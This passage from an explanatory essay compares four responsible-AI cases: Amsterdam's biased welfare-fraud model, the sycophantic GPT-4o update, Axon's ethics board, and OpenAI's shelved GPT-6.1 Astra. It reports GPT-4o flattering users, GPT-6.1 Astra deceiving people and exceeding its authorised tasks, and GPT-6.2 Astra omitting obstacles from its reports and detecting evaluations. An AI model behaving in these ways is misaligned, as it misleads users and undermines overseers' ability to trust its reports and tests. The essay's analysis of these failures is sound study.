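| Wrongly selected, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of those selected | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation. But among the people the model selected, it was more likely to be wrong about those who were Dutch. The city cared most about the burden of needless investigations, so it chose to equalise the share of applicants in each group who faced one. When the developers adjusted the training data to do this, the gap in error rates among selected people grew. So did a gap between parents and people without children, which the city hadn't looked for.

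No one seems to have predicted that the model would turn out to be biased against Dutch applicants and women. The pilot was small, at nearly 1,600 applications, so some of the new bias may have been due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly selected 10% of the men, or 80. A 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly selected 98 of them. If the model treated men and women identically, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in seven.

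Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. But the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €535,000.

A page on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account, in which the pilot gave positive results and the project ended because of the city council's concerns. The account of renewed bias is better supported, because it rests on figures the city calculated and on statements by the city's project manager. In both accounts, the Participation Council had warned of discrimination before the pilot.

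It is less clear that applicants gained from the decision. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told Pulitzer Center that stopping was "a bit like no decision". The city went back to selection by caseworkers, and in its earlier test they too had wrongly selected women and Dutch people more often.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and encouraging people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

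OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which are scores for good answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan, and an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

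| Weight of main signal and user signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Honesty |
| 50% and 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 | Flattery |

Neither signal is absurd, and the replies haven't changed. Training favours the flattering one only because user ratings now count for more.

People at OpenAI already knew that AI assistants could flatter users. In 2023, researchers at its competitor Anthropic had shown that several assistants did so, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI had also published guidelines against flattery for its models. But none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model checked for flattery.

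OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI trusted its measurements over the testers' impression and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the model's flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. In effect, the company checked the model using users' approval, the same kind of evidence that had caused the problem.

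Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the other results were good. The new rule gives testers more influence. The quick withdrawal limited the harm, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and nobody knows how many made a bad decision in those few days because the model had encouraged it.

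### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras. It considered the technology too unreliable and said Axon should at least wait until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and genders. The board also wanted the public to have a say before any city adopted face recognition. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

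Some invented numbers illustrate the board's concern about reliability. Suppose police cameras scan 10,000 people in a day, two of whom are on a list of wanted people. The software recognises both, but it also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others. That makes about ten false matches, so about 10 of the 12 people it picks out are innocent. If it wrongly matched only one in every 10,000, there would still be about one innocent person among the three it picked out, and a false match is serious for someone who then faces an armed officer.

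Axon and the board disagreed over a different product, drones armed with Tasers, the company's electric stun weapons. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of the drones. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a plan to put them in schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned in response. Axon paused the project and later formed a new advisory group.

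The Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras with face recognition in December 2025. About 50 officers took part, and the software compared faces with a list of roughly 7,000 people. Officers did not receive alerts on the street, and staff checked the matches later.

Axon called this early research, not a product launch, and said the technology had improved greatly since 2019. It also acknowledged that poor light, distance and angle could reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, which is close to the board's earlier concern. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside review. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day the police announced the trial.

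The trial doesn't necessarily go against the board's advice, which had set conditions. A small trial without alerts is one way to find out whether the software now meets them. But the people who wrote the conditions no longer had any role in deciding whether Axon had met them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

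OpenAI had foreseen these kinds of behaviour well enough to test for them and set a standard, but it apparently hadn't foreseen that its own training would produce a model that failed. The tests came only after that training. If OpenAI could have predicted the result from the design, it would presumably have trained the model differently.

The decision resembles what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update, which was to let bad behaviour block a release. Outsiders can't tell whether the promise caused it. The company had other reasons to be careful by then, because its models had become far more capable.

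In November OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The release documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), adds that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. That could make such tests less reliable in future, since a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in use.

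### Foresight, authority or neither

| Case | Who saw a danger | Could they stop the project? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Developers, welfare recipients and an outside adviser | No, only the city's leaders could | Nobody knew how the model would behave with live applications |
| GPT-4o update | Some testers, without naming the problem | No | OpenAI had no test for flattery and gave its testers too little weight |
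| Face recognition at Axon | The ethics board | No, it could only advise | The board's conditions had no guardian after 2022 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's safety staff, through tests | The company could and did | The evidence came after training |

The general danger was not a surprise in any of the four cases. Everyone involved with Smart Check knew that such models could discriminate, and flattery was a familiar fault of chatbots. But people failed to foresee which applicants the model would treat worse, or which change to the training would produce the flattery. The developers in Amsterdam couldn't have discovered which applicants would be treated worse by thinking harder, though they might have chosen a better threshold if they had considered how much their training data differed from ordinary applications.

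The GPT-4o update was partly a failure of foresight, because OpenAI knew about the danger but hadn't built a test for it. The testers also had too little authority. They had noticed something, but under the company's rules at the time, their impressions counted for less than quantitative results.

Axon's board anticipated the harm well but lacked the authority to prevent it. Unlike the Stanford panel, which can hold up a grant, the board could only withhold its approval. Its disapproval had some effect, since Axon paused the armed drones when most of the members resigned, but members can't use resignation as pressure a second time.

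The same was true of the Participation Council, whose members stopped cooperating with the city a year before the pilot. They objected to the model on principle and wanted the city to abandon it, so more accurate results would not have satisfied them. Groot Wassink, who did have the authority, waited for evidence of bias and told the council that other parties would have "rightly criticized" a decision to continue. Fear of public blame probably mattered at OpenAI and Axon too, which suggests that publicity can partly substitute for a formal veto, though it works best for harms that people can see.

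Giving critics a veto would have its own drawback. If the Participation Council had had one, Amsterdam would have saved most of the €535,000 it spent, but it might never have tested its caseworkers and found out that they were biased.

### Hindsight and the cases people hear about

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants had to decide in advance whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants read similar evidence but knew that the flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

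In hindsight, the testers' remark about GPT-4o looks like a clear warning, but judging whether OpenAI should have acted on it requires knowing how often testers say such things. Suppose they feel uneasy about 10 out of 50 updates, and two of those 10 turn out to be harmful. A company that always listened would avoid both harmful updates but also hold back eight harmless ones. That may be a good trade-off, but a single bad update isn't enough evidence to decide.

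Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council told Pulitzer Center, after the pilot had failed, that the group had distrusted Smart Check from the start. Her memory could have exaggerated this, but the council's letter from March 2022, two months before the city ran its first bias test, supports her account. In the letter, the council objected that the model would violate people's rights, but it did not predict that the model would wrongly select more women.

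The four cases are not a fair sample either. Journalists asked Amsterdam for its files in January 2023, when the city still believed it had built a fair model. They had waited months or years in similar investigations, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, but Amsterdam disclosed everything immediately and invited them to a meeting. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own model selected vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. If a city makes no predictions about harm, no one can compare them with what happened, so the best-documented failure of responsible AI comes from a city that tried unusually hard.

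The other cases became public in different ways. Millions of people could see what was wrong with GPT-4o. Axon's board published its advice, and its members resigned openly. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had been about to release, became known through a newspaper report. If OpenAI had dropped the idea a year earlier, before training, that would have been a much better example of responsible AI by design, but there would have been little to report.

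Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they published successful trials but not the others. Many countries and journals now expect them to register a trial, and the outcome they plan to measure, before the trial starts. Governments could do the same with AI projects. The invented city would register the fraud model when it first considers building it, along with a prediction such as the 4% limit on wrongly selected immigrant applicants. It would later add what happened, even if it decided not to build the model.
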